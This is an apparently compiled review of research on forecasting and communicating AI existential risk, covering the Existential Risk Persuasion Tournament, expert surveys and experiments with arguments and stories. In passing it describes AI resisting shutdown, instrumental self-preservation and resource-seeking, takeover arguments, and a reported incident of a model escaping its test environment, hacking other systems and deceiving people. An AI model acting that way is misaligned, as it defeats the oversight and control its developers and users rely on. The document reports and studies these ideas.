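| Estimated rate | Wider than 1 km: once every 575,000 to 660,000 years | As intense as COVID-19: once every 59 years. As intense as 1918: once every 400 years |
| Perceived plausibility before | 25% of the public had heard of the hazard in 1993 | Tenth for impact in the World Economic Forum's survey of January 2020 |
| Perceived plausibility after | "A very distinct possibility" to the public, in Chapman's view | First for impact in the 2021 survey |
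| Money before | Less than $500,000 in new NASA search grants in 1993 | $7.1 billion requested by President Bush in 2005 |
| Money after | $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year in 1998, $40 million in 2014 | $65 billion proposed by the White House in 2021, which Congress never funded as planned |

Infectious diseases fell from the top of the World Economic Forum's list to sixth in 2022 and out of the top ten in 2023. The forum changed its questions in those years, which may account for some of the drop, but the pattern looks much like the one seen with flood insurance. By Marani and colleagues' estimates, the chance of a new pandemic had barely changed.

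In both cases a visible event made people take the hazard more seriously, but funding came slowly or not at all. Congress had asked NASA to study asteroids four years before the collision with Jupiter, and Bush requested his $7.1 billion when there had been no recent pandemic. So a written argument can be enough to persuade some officials, while the wider public seems to respond more to events it has seen.

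A visible event is good evidence that something can happen but poor evidence of how often it does. The absence of such an event is even weaker evidence, because most people will live through many quiet years whether the danger is rare or imaginary. Someone who waits to see a pandemic or an accident caused by AI before taking the danger seriously will spend most of that time treating a real danger as imaginary.

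## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: how experts and skilled forecasters disagree

Scientists can use craters to estimate how often asteroids hit Earth, and death records to estimate how often epidemics occur. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so estimates of their probability have to rely on people's judgment. The largest effort to collect such estimates was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT was released. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

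Participants made forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then spent months debating them in teams. The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored better the closer those predictions were to the actual answers. The organizers gave prizes for good written reasons too.

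### What each group expected

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The two groups differed more about extinction.

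| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Natural or engineered pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 2.13%, while the median AI expert put it at 12%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction, presumably because they expected some people to survive a nuclear war.

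The figure for pathogens comes from only seven experts, who answered a separate survey without debate because the organizers feared that written arguments might give someone harmful ideas. Bridget Williams, who wrote up those results, notes that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Either some people gave totals that were inconsistent with their estimates for those routes, or the experts were considering a route that nobody had asked about. Tversky and Koehler's work on unpacking makes the first explanation easy to believe.

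The experts were an unrepresentative sample of their fields. The institute recruited some of them through organizations that work on existential risk. 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about such risks. About half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The 3% for AI is therefore the median estimate of 29 people who were probably more worried than most AI researchers.

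Individual estimates also varied enormously around the medians. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This seems to reflect, at least partly, how pessimistic they are in general, though they may also have been thinking about something the three dangers share, such as how well governments cope in a crisis.

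### Four months without agreement

The organizers had expected the two groups to move closer together. But Morris (2023) reports in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that on the questions where people disagreed most, such as extinction from AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they no longer risked an embarrassing score. In support, they found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

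Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more mundane reasons. One had spent 90 minutes on a single early forecast and then often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Others blamed the comment threads, the number of people who had left, or loyalty to teams.

Even with better conversations, the two groups would have needed strong evidence to agree. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. A clever argument is rarely evidence that strong, because clever people can usually produce one whether or not the danger is real.

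Reciprocal scoring seemed to offer a way to choose between the groups without waiting to see whose forecasts were right. People who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts who did best at this had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy treats this as one reason to trust the superforecasters. He also cites signs of a pessimism bias among the most worried participants and "scant evidence" on track records.

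The scoring result is weak evidence that the superforecasters' views are more accurate. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They are a small circle of people who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they could know each other's views well even if those views were wrong.

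### One in 20, or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked them for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both close to the experts' answers.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

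| | Asked for a percentage | Shown examples and asked for "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction by 2100 from AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

For extinction from any cause, the first answer is 750,000 times the second. The survey changed both the format in which it asked for probabilities and the examples it gave, so it can't show which mattered more. One reader of the institute's announcement thought the format was enough, because people meet percentages in elections and "1 in X" in lotteries. In his view, some people want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" and pick whatever number means that on the scale in front of them. Another reader suspected the examples and proposed swapping them, so that one group would see rare events as percentages and the other would see common events as "1 in X". If the first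 group then gave the lower estimates, the examples would matter more than the format.

Neither median looks like a belief people held before they were asked. Someone who answers in percentages and doesn't want to say zero will often say 1%, which is already high for the end of humanity. The other median, 1 in 15 million, is just below the probability in the newborn president example, as if people had looked for the rarest event on the list and gone a little lower. It is also hard to defend. At a rate of one impact per 100 million years, the chance of a 10-km asteroid hitting Earth by 2100 was about 1 in 1.3 million before astronomers started ruling out individual objects. The 1 in 15 million estimate has to cover the remaining asteroid risk, plus nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI.

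Any poll that reports the public's estimate of the probability of extinction has this problem. With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government deciding how much to spend would reach a very different answer depending on which poll it used.

Comparisons within a single format are much more reliable. The public's median estimate for AI was 40% of its median for all causes when the institute asked for percentages, and 50% when it asked for "1 in X". The same ratio was 38% for superforecasters and 50% for experts. It is therefore safer to use a poll to compare two risks, or to track one risk over time with the same wording, than to take any single figure literally.

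It is unknown whether the format also affects experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect than on the public because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters did give estimates far below 1%, with a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. But the reader who blamed the format replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller than it was on the public and still be enormous.

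The wording of a question can affect AI researchers' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year. Both versions ask about the same beliefs, but the answers differed on every prediction question.

Morris describes plans to study tiny probabilities directly. One is to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as death by lightning, which avoids asking for a number. Another is to have forecasters judge very rare events in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probability. A reader suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a specific figure. Two years later, the institute still listed better methods for low probabilities as future work.

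### The first 38 answers

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. These 38 questions covered AI, weapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

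| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on the same improvement in language models, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by less than four to one, while treating the four outcomes as independent would favor them by about 65 to one.

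The Olympiad is a contest for high-school students. By late 2026, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used Claude, the company's AI, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released the proof in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Some famous problems, including P versus NP, were still open when Yam News reviewed them in November.

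Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress, and the experts were further off. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

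Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of predicting no change. That rule, like Alexander's futurist who always says no, did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. This undercuts Clancy's appeal to track records, but it doesn't support the experts' higher estimates either. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned before the tournament that good short-range stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. The tournament's questions separated the two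 camps poorly. Morris explains that if worried and unworried people expect the same thing in 2030, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report, describes the result. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned participants.

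The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the skeptics had said.

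Misunderstanding does not explain much of this gap. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. Learning the answer brings two people closer only if they react to it differently. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI could act autonomously in dangerous ways, for instance by resisting attempts to shut it down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

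The remaining disagreement seemed to come from broader views of the world. Skeptics thought humanity was unlikely to go extinct rapidly because the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and asked why a more intelligent newcomer would treat humans better. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

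Each group's starting point is a choice of precedent. British officials faced a similar choice before COVID-19, between influenza and other diseases, and it misled them. The skeptics' precedent has a good general record, since assuming no change beat individual forecasters in the tournament, although it did badly on AI. The concerned group's precedent can't be checked in this way because nobody has seen a species build its own successor.

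The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median was 30% for skeptics and 40% for the concerned. Skeptics apparently find it more plausible that AI could eventually do great harm than that it will do irreversible harm this century. But the question changed both the period and the outcomes, so it is hard to tell how much each change narrowed the gap. Several skeptics also objected to being called skeptics, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

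### Whether skeptics know the arguments

Most AI researchers have not spent 80 hours on existential risk from AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He found two clusters of belief, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and another that saw future AI as an agent that might develop drives of its own.

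Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable AI would tend to protect itself and gain resources because doing so helps with almost any final goal. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated.

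Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between familiarity and people's answers was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included safety researchers, who know the terms and worry more than most. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the topic.

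He did run a better test, in which each participant read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly moved, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, and only 87 people reached this stage, but the result gives no sign that explaining the arguments would make many skeptics concerned. The 80 hours that skeptics spent in the adversarial collaboration had not made many of them concerned either.

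People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation. 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Some people must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the danger is smaller than headlines suggest but still worth working on.

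### When they expect human-level AI

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

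The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The question asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, so a respondent who expected colleagues to be slow to admit it would give a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers noticed that it had misdescribed a similar question about what panelists would say.

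Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact more than experts have. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have affected society by 2040, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Between 2025 and 2026, the most common view among superforecasters changed from AI being the technology of the decade, like credit cards, to AI being the technology of the century, like electricity.

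Individual forecasters can quickly reverse their own revisions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

### From underestimated progress to underestimated danger

People who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its danger, and the tournament participants' own answers give some support to this. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, and experts put it at 6%. Without that assumption, the same people had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225% and 2%, respectively. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate.

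But the later question was about human extinction, whether or not AI caused it. The answers, 1% and 6%, are the same as the medians that superforecasters and experts had given for extinction from any cause. Assuming AGI may therefore have changed their estimates much less than it seems, or not at all. Even if both groups became certain that AGI was coming by 2070, the experts would still think extinction six times as likely as the superforecasters would, so their different views on the speed of progress explain only a small part of their disagreement.

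The rest of the disagreement is about what a very capable AI would do and whether anyone could stop it. In the tournament, skeptics argued that killing people in remote places would be difficult and pointless, and that humans would defend themselves and would not hand over critical systems. The other side replied that an AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once. They also expected people to hand over control because it would be efficient. An AI's gold medal in mathematics is relevant to few of these points, but it weakens the claim that the necessary abilities are far off. Estimates of the risk that depended on that claim should therefore rise.

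The link between AI capabilities and risk is clearest where forecasters described it beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how certain AI capabilities would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They thought these capabilities could make the risk two to five times as high. Most of the experts had expected one of the capabilities no sooner than 2030, but AI reached it in early 2025, so by their own forecasts they had underestimated the risk as well as AI progress.

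Forecasters can predict AI's abilities accurately and still misjudge its effects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed forecasts that 421 people made for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They also expected more Americans to name technology as the country's main problem than did. Most of these forecasters were already very worried about AI, so dismissing it does not fully explain their errors.

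Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should set such numbers aside. The public survey supports them, since a government can't base a budget on a figure that falls by a factor of 750,000 when the question changes. Molly Hickman, one of the tournament's researchers, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that giving numbers still makes people say clearly what they expect, and that much of the numbers' value to policymakers is in identifying early signs of danger. Participants in the epidemic study identified one such sign by estimating how a particular capability would change the risk. When that capability arrived early, governments had a reason to act that did not depend on anyone's estimate for 2100.

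## Experiments with arguments and stories about AI catastrophe

The skeptics who spent 80 hours on the adversarial collaboration barely changed their estimates. Most people hear about AI catastrophe more briefly, from a headline, an article or a talk, and several researchers have tested the effects of such messages. Between them, their experiments measured belief (how likely people think a catastrophe is), worry, closeness (how near a danger feels to one's own life) and willingness to act. A message can change one of these without changing the others.

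### Arguments and belief

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans, conducted in four rounds. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

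In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least as large as the one between 20% and 15% would occur about 6% of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The pollsters think the counterarguments caused the decreases, because estimates rose overall in later rounds that left them out. They are probably right, but the first round was small, and they did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments.

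One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The poll presented it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was third from last at raising their estimates. A rating of "compelling" is therefore a poor guide to whether an argument supports its conclusion or how it changes people's beliefs. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

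The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. People read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. A reader of the post pointed out that people had often started with a higher figure, so they may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. This is plausible, since the median estimate in the poll was 11%. Arguments about people losing control of ordinary human processes, such as the pace of change, did best. But only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, so the ranking is rough.

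Some of the movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. The format also affected the first estimates, as it did in the "1 in X" survey. People gave lower answers when they chose from buttons that included "less than 1%".

A vivid near-future scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner was among the passages that barely changed the views of the AI professionals in Field's survey. Participants rated a summary of the risks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell most favorably. When Field asked what was implausible in the readings, one person complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and another of naive extrapolation from a graph.

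A live event at Harvard in March 2026 appeared to have a larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions after that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results for 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

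| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and some may have felt they should give a higher answer after listening to the speaker. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people.

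The pattern by familiarity is more convincing, since newcomers had the most to learn from the talk. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. After hearing many unfamiliar arguments, people might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand, which could produce some of the same pattern.

Critics of AI warnings, including Bareis and colleagues, object to describing AI as a kind of human rival. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers. They gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the articles used phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half described the same systems without such language. The wording made little or no detectable difference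 to nearly all the views they measured.

Another 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Reading it made them less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether it also made them more inclined to believe that humans might lose control of AI, one of the main routes to catastrophe.

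Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of the other groups. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which could explain some of the change in those answers. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question stayed the same.

### Victims, headlines and worry

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim, and the others used statistics to describe the same problems.

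Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading. Every story raised concern, but the stories about individual victims raised it more. Participants also found those stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. The analysis can't establish that vividness was the cause, because the researchers did not vary it separately from the presence of a victim. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. One reader of the post warned that too much specific detail can backfire and that studies like this are easy to overgeneralize.

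The experiment extends the identifiable victim effect, in which people donate more to help one identified person than to help many people described only by a number. *Compassion Fade* suggests this happens because people see one person as a coherent whole, and so think about that person more and form stronger impressions than they do of a group. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that when they taught people about the effect, people gave less to the identified victim but no more to those described only by a number.

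Recent studies have failed to reproduce these findings. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a replication database, reports that Maier and colleagues found no sign of the effect when they repeated the 2007 study. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another classic experiment, this time with 2,003 people, and found no support for the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports that appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many at increasing donations or support for policies.

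Information about a particular victim seems to affect emotions more reliably than donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a series of experiments in which information about a particular child affected people's feelings but mostly did not make them more willing to donate, and in one experiment made them less willing. Ward's finding is consistent with this because it concerned worry. Whether her readers would have done anything about AI is unknown.

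Some critics accept that warnings of extinction worry people, but object that this worry distracts them from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

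Hoes and Gilardi asked people whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. They did not ask directly how worried people were. Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Even so, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

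The experiments gave no consistent sign that extinction headlines reduced concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This suggests that the headlines distracted them from present harms, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

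People could rate every danger as serious, since rating one highly did not require rating another lower, but newspapers have limited space and governments have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

### Making a distant danger feel close

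Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Campaigners often try to reduce it, on the theory that people ignore dangers that seem to threaten only other people. But people can worry about dangers they don't expect to affect them much. Travis M.'s survey in *What's scaring people about AI?* found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and that only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

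*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people write a story about their own life in a possible future. The tool asks about their circumstances, drafts an opening and suggests continuations as they write. The researchers tested it in two experiments on subjects other than AI. In the first (1,007 people), participants imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because cuts to US science funding had left too few doctors in training. In the second (894 people), they imagined a day on which satellite services failed because of a cyberattack.

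Other participants read an expert-written story on the same subject, or used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences between groups in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A difference of 0.5 would put the average person who used the tool above about 69% of the comparison group.

| Effect of co-writing a personal future | Science funding | Satellite security |
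|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The danger felt closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but policy views changed much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite issue and divided people more by ideology. Consistent with this explanation, effects in the science-funding experiment were larger among people who knew little about the subject. The explanation is reasonable but unproven, partly because the researchers used different policy questions in the two experiments.

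If they are right, personal stories may have less effect on views of AI policy as people's opinions about AI become more fixed. Such stories might work better for a danger that few people have considered, though nobody has tested them on an AI catastrophe.

Participants' comments show why detail is risky. The 14-month wait helped some of them picture the consequences of the cuts, while others found it unbelievable. One person called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they thought less about the policy.

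Climate researchers have had less success with a similar idea. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from 2050, in the name of a stranger or their own child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to a tree-planting charity, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's.

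These results include only parents who opened both futures they were offered, one with strong climate policies and one without. More parents did so in the report group (659) than in the two letter groups (515 and 480), so the groups may have differed in more than what they read. Still, the estimated effects on policy support were almost exactly zero. Powdthavee and colleagues also cite research suggesting that most people already see climate change as real and immediate, so distance may not be what keeps them from acting.

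### Messages meant to produce action

People can think a catastrophe is likely without treating it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a 2026 poll in which 27% of US voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6% named AI among their top two issues. Campaigners therefore want to know which messages make people act.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four and picked the most and least compelling message in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about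 extinction did worst.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of the six themes would bring people out to protest. The survey also didn't require anyone to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and a single unpopular message was enough to pull down the average for mental health.

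Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages fail because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to relate the danger to. Their survey did not test these explanations. Avoidance of death can't fully explain the failure, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than extinction messages.

The researchers wanted to find a way to mobilize the public, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for rules that reduce AI risks more generally. This could work for rules that address several dangers at once, such as safety testing. But a government could satisfy voters who want protection from layoffs without protecting them from an AI that escapes human control.

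*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, suggests that some people need to hear about a real event before they take a catastrophe seriously. Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

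The second version replaced those warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the consultancy, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. The second version also differed in other ways, such as openly admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

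### Vivid stories and weak extinction messages

Ward's experiment seems to support telling vivid stories about AI, while the message survey by Trippenbach and colleagues seems to support not talking about the worst outcome. These findings are compatible because Ward compared two ways of describing the same danger and measured concern, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared different dangers and asked what would make people act.

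Suppose 3% of people sign a petition after a plain message about extinction and 5% after a vivid one, while 8% sign after a plain message about jobs and 10% after a vivid one. Vividness then increases signing for both subjects, but fewer people sign for extinction than for jobs with either kind of message. To check whether people respond this way, researchers would have to randomly assign them to a plain or vivid message about one of the two subjects and count real signatures.

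Extinction may also be unusually hard to describe vividly. The nerve agent story was fictional, but everyone can picture a person being poisoned. An AI takeover resembles nothing familiar, and each invented step gives the listener something to doubt. In the experiment on an invented disease, trying to imagine unfamiliar symptoms made the disease seem less likely. A similar reaction could explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though nobody has tested this directly.

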